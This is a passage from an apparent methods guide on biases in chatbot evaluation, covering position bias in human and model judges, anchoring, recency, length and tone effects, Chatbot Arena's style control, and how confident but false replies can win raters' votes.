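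The experts tended to favour the second answer. Wu and Aji describe the crowdworkers inconsistently. In their introduction, they call crowdworkers "(almost) unbiased" about order, but in their analysis they report a "distinct and notable preference" for the first answer. If the preference is real, it is good evidence of position bias, because every answer came first as often as second.

The experts' result is much less certain, and it doesn't establish that expertise makes people favour the second reply. With 200 votes and no real bias, the second reply's share would fall between 43% and 57% in about 95% of such tests, and the experts' many ties leave fewer votes to count. In a sample that small, the better replies may also have come second more often by chance. Detecting an order term of 0.2 reliably takes roughly 800 untied votes.

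A much larger set of comparisons can't show whether people have a position bias. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, combined three collections of human preferences into 27,734 pairs and randomly relabelled the two replies in each pair after people had voted. The reply labelled second was the preferred one almost exactly half the time, but random relabelling would put about half of the winners second even if every voter had always picked the reply on the left.

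Figures that seem to show a strong human bias need similar care. In Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues' *PRIMEAPE* (2026), annotators compared replies from five language models. Excluding ties, they preferred reply A in 58% to 64% of judgements on every criterion except safety. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), individual raters judging aesthetic quality chose option A in 52.8% to 70.0% of comparisons.

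Figures like these measure position bias only if each model is as likely to be A as B. If software listed five models in a fixed order, the first would be A in all four of its pairs and the last would never be A. A strong model near the top of the list would then raise the share of votes for A even if raters ignored position. Mikhailov and colleagues present their figures as a description of people's preferences, not as a measure of position bias.

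Direct measurements of position bias in human annotators are scarce, partly because annotators may remember pairs they have already judged. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *FiRE*, tested position bias in language models that judged translations, but decided not to test it in their human annotators. They argue that annotators who see a pair again in reverse order may remember the sentences or their earlier judgements, which would contaminate the result. This is a good reason not to show the same person both orders, but they could have estimated the average effect by giving the two orders to different people.

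Some evidence suggests that people have a position bias, but studies differ on its direction and give no reliable estimate of its size. A research team that randomised the order of the replies and saved it can estimate d from the votes it has already collected. That estimate is a better guide than a figure from another group of raters who used a different screen.

### Model judges

Position bias is much easier to measure in a model judge, a language model used in place of a human rater. An earlier request doesn't affect the model's answer to a new one unless someone includes it, so researchers can present the same pair of replies twice, once in each order. Several papers from 2026 did this and found large effects.

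Mikhailov and colleagues tested 12 model judges on their 2,205 pairs of replies, with ties allowed. The table shows results for five of the judges, averaged over seven languages and five criteria. In the cases not shown, the judge declared a tie in only one of the two orders.

| Judge | Chose the first reply in both orders | Chose the second reply in both orders | Same verdict in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
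| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.7% | 3.5% | 31.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 22.1% | 6.7% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.9% | 5.7% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 6.1% | 83.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.2% | 3.3% | 87.4% |

Qwen2.5-7B strongly favoured the first reply, while GPT-5 slightly favoured the second. Qwen3-32B had almost no overall preference for either position, but nearly a third of its verdicts still changed when the replies swapped places. A judge can therefore look unbiased on average even though order affects many of its verdicts. Averaged over all 12 judges, the bias was strongest for the question about relevance and weakest for the one about naturalness.

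Wedgwood and colleagues' data can be used to measure order effects in models, because the models saw the replies in the new random order. GPT-5.1 chose the second reply 53.1% of the time, Gemini 3 Flash 52.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 61.2%. If every pair had been evenly matched, Claude's figure would correspond to an order term of about −0.46, more than twice the size of the one in the worked example. Many of the pairs were probably uneven, which would make the true effect larger. Claude Sonnet 4, the previous version, had almost no overall bias in Mikhailov and colleagues' test. The difference may come from the model, the prompt or the tie option, which Wedgwood and colleagues' judges didn't have.

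The size of the effect varies just as much in other tests. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four models had to choose between two summaries and could not declare a tie. GPT-OSS-120b picked the same position in both orders for 24% of the pairs. DeepSeek-V3.1 did so for 53%, about as often as random guessing would (50%). *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* covers 27 runs in which language models chose between texts. Position decided between 8% and 84% of the items, with a median of 40%.

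Gao and colleagues' seven judges changed their verdicts on more than 30% of English-to-Chinese translation pairs when the order changed. The judges weren't consistently less stable on difficult pairs, meaning those on which the human annotators disagreed. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that GPT-4 was more stable when one model was much weaker, because three people can all agree that one translation is better even when the difference is small.

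A judge with good average accuracy can also give unstable verdicts. Gao and colleagues combined DeepSeek-R1's judgements of faithfulness, fluency and style into one overall verdict on each pair of translations. These verdicts agreed with the human annotators' on 65.3% of pairs in the original order and 65.9% in the reverse order, yet almost a quarter of them changed when the order was reversed. Agreement barely moved because roughly as many verdicts became right as became wrong. Such verdicts are good enough for ranking two translation systems over a large test, but not for deciding which of two particular translations is better.

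A model can favour a position even when it judges only one reply. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) gave models a list of possible scores, each with a description, and asked them to pick one. Some models picked the first option too often and others the last. Averaging ten judgements worked about as well with the list in random orders as in exactly balanced ones. For the models that benefited, three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement. A few random orders are therefore usually enough, and exact balance is more useful in small tests.

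None of these figures can replace measuring order effects in human raters. The models differ so much in the size of the effect, and even in its direction, that there is no typical value to use. People can also look back and forth between two replies on a screen, whereas a model receives them as one long text. A team that uses a model judge should at least run each comparison in both orders.

### Anchoring on a scored reply

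In *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020) tested the continuous scale with and without the scored human reply to find out how much that reply had mattered in Santhanam and Shaikh's earlier experiment. All 77 crowdworkers scored replies from three chatbots to 50 Reddit conversations, but only about half saw the human reply and its score of 100. Some answered the questions about readability and coherence on one screen, and others on separate screens. The study measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, as in the earlier experiment.

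| Questions | Scored human reply | Average score | Agreement on readability | Agreement on coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On one screen | Hidden | 58.92 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| On one screen | Shown | 72.94 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| On separate screens | Hidden | 61.25 | 0.87 | 0.15 |
| On separate screens | Shown | 69.02 | 0.84 | 0.73 |

When raters saw the human reply and its score, they scored the chatbots' replies an average of 14 points higher if both questions were on one screen and 8 points higher if they were on separate screens. The scores moved towards 100 even though the replies were no better. Agreement between raters also rose in three of the four comparisons. Without the human reply, raters who had both questions on one screen agreed about as well as those who ranked the replies in the earlier experiment, so much of the continuous scale's apparent advantage probably came from showing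 raters the scored human reply.

Santhanam and colleagues can't tell whether the number or the text caused the change, because raters saw either both or neither. The number seems the more likely cause, but the human replies came from Reddit, and a chatbot's reply may have looked better next to a strange human reply. Each group also had only 18 to 22 people, so the smaller differences between groups and the very low figure of 0.15 may not recur in a larger test.

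The experiment also casts doubt on any absolute score from a test with a labelled benchmark. A chatbot that scores 73 in such a test looks close to a human at 100, but it would have scored 59 without the label.

The items a rater has already seen could have a similar effect. A rater who starts with a poor reply, such as "I like tomatoes. What do you do for a living?", may score the next sensible one generously, while one who starts with excellent replies may be harsher. Practice examples can do the same, as the DialoGPT team suspected of theirs. Santhanam and colleagues used the same anchor throughout, so their figures don't show how strongly one item affects the next. Shuffling the items separately for each rater still helps, because it keeps the same early item from influencing everyone. Side-by-side comparison should also reduce the problem, since raters judge each reply against the one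 next to it and don't need to remember what a score of 3 means.

### Recent turns in a conversation

Smith and colleagues found that final ratings depended more on the last few replies than on the early ones. This recency effect is different from a preference for the second of two replies. Suppose a rater would give one reply in a six-reply conversation a 2 and the other five a 4. If every reply counts equally, the average is 3.7 wherever the bad reply comes. If the last reply counts double, the average is still 3.7 when the bad reply comes first, but falls to 3.4 when it comes last.

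Counterbalancing can't remove the extra weight raters give to the end of a conversation, because each turn responds to the ones before it. If a chatbot's advice about tomatoes came before the question about an allotment that led to it, the conversation would make no sense. It is also hard to say how much weight the ending should have. A conversation that starts awkwardly and ends well may really be better than one that does the opposite, so some of the extra weight may reflect reasonable judgement rather than forgetting.

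The best remedy is to collect judgements during the conversation as well as at the end. If raters judge every turn, researchers can weight the turns equally and compare the result with the final rating. A large gap may mean that raters forgot the early turns, or that they cared more about how the conversation ended. Asking some raters to reread the conversation before they give a final rating can help separate these explanations. If the gap shrinks, forgetting was probably part of the cause. Using the same number of turns in every conversation also matters, because a mistake in a chatbot's third reply will lower its final rating more if the conversation stops there than if it continues for another ten turns.

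## Length, formatting and tone

Chatbot X's reply about the tomatoes has 27 words, and the chutney joke has 15. Chatbot X uses capital letters throughout, congratulates the gardener and ends with a question. A rater may prefer its reply for any of these reasons, regardless of what it says about tomatoes. Such a vote shows style bias if the researcher wants to measure something else.

### One chatbot, two reply lengths

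Smith and colleagues ran a fairly well-controlled test of reply length in open-domain dialogue. Their main BlenderBot had to write at least 20 tokens (words or parts of words) in every reply. They compared it with the same model without that minimum, which wrote much shorter replies. The table shows the win rate of the version with longer replies.

| What the rater did | Preferred | More human | More interesting |
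|---|---|---|---|
| Chose between two replies at every turn | 74% | 79% | 84% |
| Chose between two conversations with people | 77% | 77% | 85% |
| Chose between two conversations that bots had with themselves | 82% | 83% | 73% |
| Judged each reply from one bot, yes or no | 55% | 52% | 60% |
| Rated one bot from 1 to 5 after the conversation | 58% | 59% | 65% |

The longer version won 73% to 85% of the time when raters compared the two directly, but 52% to 65% when they judged each version alone. The direct-comparison figures count conversations won, excluding the first turn. When individual votes are counted instead, the longer version won 63% to 68% of the time, which is still higher than most of the results from judging each version alone.

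Smith and colleagues suggest that seeing both versions together makes the difference in length much more obvious. Someone who reads a nine-word reply on its own has no reason to think it short, but it looks short next to a 25-word reply. If people tend to like longer replies, that preference affects their votes more when the replies are shown side by side.

Part of the gap may come from how the win rates for single bots were calculated. They compare scores that usually came from different people, and differences in how strict those people were push the win rates towards 50%. But Smith and colleagues used the same method for the other two pairs of bots, and there, rating single bots after a conversation separated the bots at least as well as choosing between whole conversations did. Choosing between conversations worked much better only for length, as the explanation about visibility predicts.

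The raters' written reasons show that they noticed length. Those who chose the longer version often used words such as "detailed" and "longer", while those who chose the shorter one wrote "simple", "short" and "direct". The second group also gave shorter reasons, averaging 7.7 words compared with 8.9. Smith and colleagues think these raters may have paid less attention to detail. The raters may also just write briefly and like others to do the same.

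The training examples could have encouraged a preference for length. Crowdworkers who compared replies turn by turn first had to pick the better reply in four practice pairs. One pair contrasted "Hi." with a greeting that included a question and some news, and another contrasted "Ok. Cool" with two full sentences of encouragement. The longer reply was evidently the right answer in both. These examples could explain the equally large effect in comparisons of whole conversations only if those raters had similar training, but the mistake is easy to avoid.

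Longer replies didn't win on every turn. On the first, they got 40% of the votes for preference and 38% for sounding human. Each figure comes from a few dozen votes, so the result may be due to chance, but it would make sense for people to want a short answer to a greeting like "Hi!".

The test also doesn't separate length from content. A chatbot that has to keep writing may add a question, a detail or an opinion, and raters may have liked the addition rather than the extra words. Using one model for both versions rules out differences in training and size, but isolating length would require comparing a reply with a longer copy that adds no new content.

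### Long, tidy replies against short human ones

People chatting with a friend have little reason to write more than a line or two, because the friend can always ask for more. They skip capitals, leave out context and make jokes that only the friend will get. Chatbots typically write complete, punctuated and polite sentences. In a test that compares the two, the replies therefore differ greatly in style in nearly every item, and showing them side by side draws attention to the difference.

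In the DialoGPT evaluation, the reranked replies that beat the Reddit users' were also longer on average. The BlenderBot test makes it more plausible, though not certain, that length decided those votes.

Style can win votes directly, and it can also help raters recognise which reply came from a machine. These effects may work in opposite directions, since Zhu and colleagues found that people chose a text less often when it had an AI label. Suppose a chatbot's reply and a human's are equally good in content, but the chatbot's win rate rises ten percentage points because of its reply's length and falls five because raters recognise it as a machine. The chatbot then wins 55% of the comparisons. If the two effects were the same size, it would win 50% and the test would look unbiased.

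Readers don't always mark human replies down for being short. On Reddit posts asking for academic advice, Wedgwood and colleagues found that users tended to prefer concise, informal comments, whereas GPT-5.1, acting as a judge, favoured longer and more formal ones. Across these posts and a similar set asking for legal advice, the model agreed with the Reddit users only about 30% of the time. Unlike most crowdworkers, these users knew the forum, which may be why they preferred informal comments.

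### Adding style to the Bradley–Terry formula

Public leaderboards have the same problem with comparisons between chatbots, and some of them correct for it statistically. The best-known is Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a message, receive replies from two unnamed models and vote for one. The method, called style control, adds a term for the difference in style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

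P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b + g·z)))

Here z is how much longer A's reply is than B's, in standard deviations, and g is how much one standard deviation of extra length adds to the log-odds. The length term works like the term for order, except that z varies between pairs of replies.

Suppose A and B are equally strong, A's reply is one standard deviation longer, and g is 0.4. A then wins 1/(1 + exp(−0.4)), or about 60%, of the votes because of length alone. If A's reply is two standard deviations longer, it wins about 69%. Correcting for length can also reverse a result. If the human replies are stronger than the chatbot's by 0.2, but the chatbot's are one standard deviation longer, the chatbot has a net advantage of 0.2 and wins 55% of the votes, whereas it would win 45% at equal length.

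Software estimates the strengths and g together by finding the values that best fit the votes. This only works if the difference in length varies between comparisons. Suppose a test has one chatbot and one set of human replies, and the chatbot's reply is always longer by the same amount. A 60% win rate for the chatbot could then equally result from a stronger chatbot and no length effect, or from equal strengths and a large length effect. A leaderboard has thousands of votes on many models, which is enough to estimate g quite well, but a small test against human replies often doesn't have enough variation. Adding a second chatbot that writes briefly, or some longer human replies, would help.

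LMSYS, the research group that then ran Chatbot Arena, describes the first version of its style control in *Does style matter?* (2024). The team measured length in tokens and counted headings, bold passages and lists. For each feature, they divided the difference between the two replies by their total. A 20-token gap therefore counts as 0.02 between replies of 500 and 520 tokens, but as 0.33 between replies of 20 and 40 tokens. In the allotment item, chatbot X's reply and the joke differ by 12/42, or 0.29, when length is counted in words. The team then put all the features on a common scale.

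Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit is a standard deviation, a reply that is one unit longer than an otherwise equal reply wins 56% of the time. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, probably because long replies contain more lists and the list term absorbed some of the effect of length. Headings and lists are rare in small talk, so length and tone are the main concerns in open-domain dialogue.

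### How the rankings moved

Style control changed the order of the models a good deal. Several models can share a rank in this table.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

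Grok-2-mini fell twelve places and Claude 3 Opus rose six, while the top model stayed first. Controlling for formatting moved Claude 3 Opus much further than controlling for length did, even though the formatting coefficients are small. A small change in score can move a model several places when many models have similar scores, and a model that formats nearly every reply the same way gains or loses a little in almost every comparison.

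These models are long out of date, but the method is still in use. The site's operators have since become a company, first called LMArena and now Arena. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* analyzes votes from April to July 2025 and reports that the style coefficients were fairly stable over time. Arena's *FAQ* gives style control as a reason for using the Bradley–Terry model, which is easy to extend with new features. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* made the ranking code public, so anyone can apply the method to their own votes. Scale AI's rival leaderboard has also adopted the idea, and its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) has a section on style control.

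Arena doesn't use the same style correction for all its rankings. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), it went back to the plain Bradley–Terry model for search assistants in August 2025, after noticing that style affected votes on search differently from votes on ordinary chat. A style coefficient from a general leaderboard may therefore be wrong for a test of casual conversation, where a long reply can be tiresome.

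In May 2026, Arena added two more terms after it began interrupting some ordinary chats to ask users to choose between two replies. One corrects for a tendency to choose the reply on the left, and the other for an advantage that models had when a model from the same company had written the earlier turns. Models may have had this advantage because users liked replies in the style they had been reading, though Arena doesn't say so. If that is the reason, a chatbot's tidy reply would be at a slight disadvantage after a conversation between two people.

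### Warmth and agreement

In April 2025, Arena extended style control to emojis and tone. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a language model, sorted the chatbot's tone in each conversation into five categories, from very negative to very positive. Replies with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. A positive tone still had a strong effect when the formula left out formatting. Once Arena controlled for style, tone and emojis, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose.

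The 64% and 78% don't measure the effect of tone alone. If the better models also tended to be more cheerful, these figures would include some of the effect of their other qualities. The regression partly corrects for this by estimating a separate strength for each model, but a model may also be more cheerful on the questions it answers well. Arena acknowledges that tone and quality may be correlated in ways it can't observe.

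Even very negative replies beat neutral ones 54% of the time, and they beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time. Arena suggests that many users in these comparisons had asked the chatbot to make fun of them, in which case a polite refusal is the worse reply. Neutral replies lost to every other tone except mildly negative. This could put human replies from casual conversation at a disadvantage, because a stranger may read a short, dry remark as neutral even if a friend would find it affectionate.

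Developers can take advantage of raters' tastes. LMArena described Meta's experimental Llama 4 Maverick as a "customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It said that Meta should have made this clearer, and changed its own policies for developers. In an example ranking without style control that LMArena published with its code, this version still comes ninth. It falls when tone is controlled for, which suggests that some of its appeal came from its tone, though Meta may have improved other things too.

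Wedgwood and colleagues held length constant and looked for other differences between replies that predicted which one people or models preferred. Both people and the three model judges preferred replies that treated a situation in terms of emotion, empathy or spirituality to those that treated it as a challenge or a chance for personal growth. This preference was at least seven percentage points weaker in people than in the models. Model judgements may therefore overstate how much people want sympathy.

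None of these results separates warmth from flattery or agreement. Arena's "very positive" category covers enthusiastic, cheerful and highly encouraging replies. Chatbot X could get that label by congratulating the gardener, calling them a natural, or taking their side against the neighbours about July. Taking their side would be a mistake if July is too late, while congratulating them would still be polite.

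To test whether raters like agreement, researchers need a subject with no right answer. Suppose the gardener says that tomatoes are more fun to grow than beans. Researchers could write one reply that agrees and one that favors beans, each in a warm and a plain version of about the same length. Comparing the two warm replies shows whether raters like agreement, and comparing the two agreeing replies shows whether they like warmth. To test flattery, researchers could add praise for the gardener's taste to one of two otherwise identical replies. Confidence is also part of tone, but it needs a different test because it can make a false statement harder to notice.

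### Removing quality along with style

The main objection to style control is that length and friendliness can be real merits. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where a step-by-step explanation makes an answer longer and better. Suppose chatbot A usually includes such an explanation and chatbot B doesn't. Suppose also that A's replies are one standard deviation longer, A wins 60% of the votes, and g is 0.4. Style control then rates the two as equal. It would do the same if A had padded its replies with repetition, because the formula includes the number of tokens but not whether they improve the answer.

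The objection is particularly strong for tone in open-domain dialogue. Someone who has waited two years for an allotment may mainly want to be congratulated, and "Congratulations!" is arguably the best word in chatbot X's reply. A ranking that removes the effect of friendliness may be useful to someone choosing a model to summarise documents, but it leaves out much of what people want from a conversation.

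Style control can also remove too little. A formula with terms for length, headings, bold text and lists doesn't correct for capital letters, politeness or the habit of ending with a question, unless these correlate with the features it includes. The omitted features may be the most important differences when chatbot replies are compared with human ones.

LMSYS describes its analysis as observational, and it planned randomised trials in which it would vary style deliberately. Until a team has evidence from such trials, it should report the win rate both with and without style control. The uncorrected rate shows which replies people preferred as written. The corrected rate helps show how far that preference depends on style, but it doesn't measure quality alone. If a chatbot still beats the human replies after the correction, length probably isn't the main reason. If its lead disappears, researchers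 have to read the replies to find out whether the extra words were useful.

### Matching lengths and rewriting replies

Researchers can instead make the replies more alike before anyone votes. The easiest way is to give the chatbot and the human writer the same word limit, or to keep only pairs of similar length.

In Gueorguieva and colleagues' work on empathy, GPT-4 Turbo's replies happened to have the same average length as the freelancers', so average length can't explain why GPT-4 Turbo beat them. Mikhailov and colleagues compared model judges with people on overall quality. When one reply was at least twice as long as the other, the judges favoured the longer one 9.1 percentage points more often than people did. When the lengths differed by less than 25%, the gap was −0.2 points. Matching lengths therefore seems to remove the judges' additional preference for longer replies, although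 this doesn't show how it affects people's own preference.

Replies matched by length may not be typical. If people usually write 15 words and a chatbot usually writes 27, pairs of equal length will contain unusually long human replies or unusually short chatbot replies. A 15-word limit avoids discarding pairs, but the test then measures how well the chatbot writes 15-word messages, which may not be how anyone uses it. That drawback is acceptable if a researcher wants to know whether a chatbot has anything better to say than a person, but not if the researcher wants to know which reply users would rather receive.

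Rewriting both replies in one style goes further. Light editing is fairly safe. Correcting the capitals, for example, turns the joke into "Ha, my dad planted his in July once. We ate green tomato chutney till Easter," which is still a short joke but less obviously the human reply. Full rewriting is riskier because an editor who makes the joke as polite as chatbot X's reply will probably ruin it, and one who tidies chatbot X's reply may correct the claim about three weeks without thinking. If a language model does the rewriting, both replies may also sound like that model.

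A more informative design keeps the original replies and adds restyled copies, so that raters can compare two versions that differ only in style. Mikhailov and colleagues mention RM-Bench, a benchmark for automatic judges that includes style variants for this purpose. Researchers could test the human reply by showing half the raters the original joke and the other half the edited one, each against chatbot X's reply. If the joke does better with capitals, the human writer lost votes because of presentation.

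### Asking about style separately

The remaining option is to leave the replies unchanged and ask annotators more than one question about them. Mikhailov and colleagues did this in seven languages. Annotators compared two model replies to the same request and decided which was more relevant, more natural, more truthful, safer and better overall, giving a written reason each time. The table shows how often they preferred the longer reply, adjusted for ties.

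| Language | Relevance | Naturalness | Truthfulness | Safety | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 58.6% | 49.9% | 50.1% | 49.7% | 60.9% |
| French | 78.8% | 48.6% | 47.7% | 49.5% | 78.0% |
| Hindi | 85.6% | 84.2% | 72.3% | 56.3% | 86.7% |
| Norwegian | 55.9% | 48.4% | 49.7% | 51.3% | 58.3% |
| Spanish | 52.9% | 56.7% | 50.6% | 49.3% | 58.4% |
| Urdu | 68.3% | 64.4% | 68.3% | 50.1% | 68.5% |
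| Yoruba | 57.6% | 63.6% | 61.6% | 50.9% | 63.9% |
| Average | 65.4% | 59.4% | 57.2% | 51.0% | 67.8% |

Longer replies had the largest advantage on overall quality and relevance, and almost none on safety. In English, annotators chose the longer reply 61% of the time for overall quality but only half the time for naturalness. Asking only about overall quality would have hidden these differences. In about 10% of all comparisons, annotators preferred one reply for one specific quality and the other reply for a different one.

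A figure near 50% can mean that people ignored length or that they hardly ever chose a winner. In French, 95% of the naturalness judgements were ties, so the 48.6% is almost no evidence about the effect of length. Across all seven languages, 95% of safety judgements and 72% of truthfulness judgements were ties. In Yoruba, where only 28% of the truthfulness judgements were ties, the longer reply won about two-thirds of the rest, assuming each tie was counted as half a win. Longer replies may have contained more correct information or may just have looked better informed.

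The large differences between languages don't show that Hindi speakers like long replies more than Norwegian speakers do. Fifteen annotators covered all seven languages. Only one person judged each pair, and a colleague or the team's lead then reviewed the judgment, so a few people's tastes could decide the result for a language. The longer replies also tended to come from particular models. In Hindi, GPT-4o-mini averaged 298 words per reply and a Mistral model 120. If GPT-4o-mini also wrote better Hindi, its replies would win for that reason, but the table would show a preference for length.

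These were also mostly replies to requests for information or help, and they averaged more than 200 words. People who prefer a 300-word explanation to a 200-word one may not prefer a 27-word reply to a 15-word one in a chat about an allotment.

Asking about style separately doesn't stop it from influencing the other answers. The same annotator answered all five of Mikhailov and colleagues' questions about a pair, so someone who liked a long reply may have rated it higher on every question. Giving each question to different raters would reduce this effect. Researchers can also add direct questions, such as "Which reply is a better length?" and "Which reply is friendlier?" If most people who chose chatbot X also say that the joke was too short, the researcher learns that they wanted more than the joke gave them, which a correction for length can't show.

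Replacing the annotators with a model judge would probably make length matter more. On the same pairs, Mikhailov and colleagues' 12 model judges chose the longer reply 64.9% of the time on average, compared with 60.2% for human annotators, and the gap was widest for naturalness. When the annotators called a tie but a model judge picked a winner, it picked the longer reply 69% of the time.

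## How a false reply can win

Later that summer, the gardener with the allotment writes that their tomato plants are covered in flowers but have no fruit, and that they haven't seen a bee all week. Raters compare two invented replies.

| Reply | Source (hidden from the rater) |
|---|---|
| Oh, you're so close! Tomatoes can't set fruit without bees, so pop some lavender next to them and you'll be picking in no time. Which variety did you go for? | Chatbot X |
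| they don't need bees. give the stems a shake | Human |

The human is right. Tomato flowers can pollinate themselves, and shaking the plant helps release the pollen. Chatbot X gets the main point wrong, but its reply is encouraging, is well written and shows interest in the gardener. The human reply is unsympathetic and could easily seem rude. A rater who knows nothing about tomatoes can see that the replies disagree, but can't tell from reading them which is right.

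### Checking takes time

None of the usual questions is about truth, and judging accuracy takes extra work even for a rater who cares about it. Anyone can tell within seconds that chatbot X's reply is friendly and fluent, but most people would have to look up whether tomatoes need bees. Raters who are paid per task have little reason to do so. In *HYBRIDIALOGUE*, Nakamura, Levy and colleagues (2022) paid crowdworkers $0.10 for a rating task they expected to take less than 30 seconds, which comes to at least $12 an hour. A worker who spent two minutes on each task would earn $3 an hour.

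To encourage careful reading, Wu and Aji prevented crowdworkers from submitting a judgement for the first 20 seconds. Most people need more than twice that long to read two 100-word answers, and longer still to check them. The experts in the same study took about two minutes per comparison.

### Three major errors against fifty words

Wu and Aji's experiment shows how much a false statement hurts a reply compared with other faults. GPT-4 wrote 12 versions of each answer, six of about 100 words and six of about 50, and the researchers corrected them by hand where it hadn't followed instructions. At each length, one version was correct, three contained factual errors that varied in number and severity, and two contained language mistakes typical of an English learner. The major errors were obvious. One answer about coping with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", an invented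 combination of flute-playing and yoga.

Wu and Aji turned the votes on every pair of versions into Elo ratings, which work like Bradley–Terry strengths on a different scale. All versions start at 1,000, and a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The table shows five of the 12 versions.

| Version of the answer | Crowdworkers | Experts | GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 |
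| About three minor errors, 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 |
| About three major errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 |
| Correct but ungrammatical, 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 |

Crowdworkers rated the long answers with major errors 55 Elo points above the short correct ones, which gives the long answers an expected win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−55/400)), or about 58%, with ties counted as half a win. But the experts' ratings imply that the short correct answers would win about 69% of the time.

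The crowdworkers gave some weight to the errors. When both answers had about 100 words, the correct one would beat the one with major errors about 59% of the time. But three major errors lowered an answer's score with crowdworkers by 66 points, while halving its length lowered it by 121. With experts, the errors lowered the score by 270 points and the shorter length by 133.

A vote for the longer answer can be reasonable. An answer with three errors may contain more good advice than a correct one half its length, and Wu and Aji point out that judges were asked to consider the level of detail. The experts' figures are rough because each version appeared in only about 33 of their 200 comparisons. Their 137-point preference for the short correct answer could be partly chance, though the 270-point penalty for major errors is probably too large for that.

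Crowdworkers rated grammatical mistakes about as harshly as major factual errors. GPT-4 rated the grammatical mistakes more harshly than the factual errors, and would choose a well-written false answer over a clumsy true one about 63% of the time. This suggests that untidy writing could lose a truthful human reply some votes, especially from a model judge, although people who chat in lower case rarely make mistakes as bad as the ones in this test.

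### Confidence and general impressions

It's easier to doubt "I think tomatoes might need bees" than "Tomatoes can't set fruit without bees," which sounds like common knowledge. Hosking and colleagues tested whether a confident tone makes errors harder to find. They told five language models to respond either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. Crowdworkers, who didn't see these instructions, marked the errors in each output. The researchers themselves then checked a sample of about 60 outputs for each instruction. The table leaves out refusals to answer.

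| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers marked a factual error | The researchers marked a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

As the tone became more confident, crowdworkers marked fewer errors and the researchers marked more. The samples are small enough that the differences between the researchers' three figures could be due to chance, but chance is a much less plausible explanation for the gap between 2.2% and 24.6%. The researchers knew what they were testing, and they describe their checks as a useful but not strictly unbiased estimate of the true error rate.

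Crowdworkers missed this many errors even though they were told to look facts up. Difficult vocabulary doesn't explain the gap between them and the researchers, because the gap was no smaller in simple language. Crowdworkers marked factual errors in 5.1% of outputs in simple language, while the researchers marked them in 25.0%. For complex language, the figures were 4.4% and 18.6%.

Confident outputs also received higher scores for overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68 between quality and how assertive raters found the text. Hosking and colleagues can't tell whether confidence raises the score or good answers just tend to sound confident. If confidence does raise the score, people both like a confident false reply more and suspect it less. Replies that admit uncertainty may score poorly in the same test. The instruction to be cautious raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and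 in an earlier experiment refusing to answer lowered overall scores far more than factual errors did.

A good impression can also affect judgements unrelated to confidence. Crowdworkers found repetition in only 1.2% of the authoritative outputs, while the researchers found it in 10.5%. Raters also marked texts that answered the wrong request as less factual. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form an early opinion of a text that influences every later judgement. In the bee item, someone who already likes chatbot X may rate its reply as more knowledgeable, relevant and accurate without considering each quality separately.

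The effect may also work against human writers. In the earlier experiment, crowdworkers marked factual errors in 8.3% of texts written by people and in 4.2% to 6.9% of those from four language models. Nobody checked these judgements, so the human texts may have contained more errors or just seemed less authoritative.

Wu and Aji, and Hosking and colleagues, had raters judge answers to questions, news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides rather than casual dialogue. People expect information from these kinds of text. Raters who think they are reading small talk will probably check facts even less.

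### Fluent, engaging and wrong in conversation

Evidence from dialogue is more limited, but it shows that a reply's appeal does not always match its accuracy. Nakamura and colleagues trained two versions of a small DialoGPT model to answer questions about Wikipedia articles and tables. One received only the conversation, while the other also received the passage or table entry that contained the answer. Crowdworkers rated the replies for 200 test conversations from 1 to 5.

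| Quality | Conversation only | Conversation and source |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 3.88 | 3.59 |
| Fluency | 3.98 | 3.68 |
| Accuracy, judged against the human answer | 3.13 | 3.49 |

The version without the source was more fluent and coherent but less accurate. Its average score across the three qualities was 3.66, compared with 3.59 for the version with the source, so reporting only the average would have ranked the less accurate version first.

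One question asked which song a duo had performed to win a contest, and the version with the source replied, "Yes, they performed to win the song La det swinge." The title is right, but the sentence is garbled. The same version stated in fluent English that Spain's immigrant population had risen by 700,000 in 1998, but the passage gave the year as 2005. A rater who saw neither the passage nor the human answer would probably prefer the sentence about Spain.

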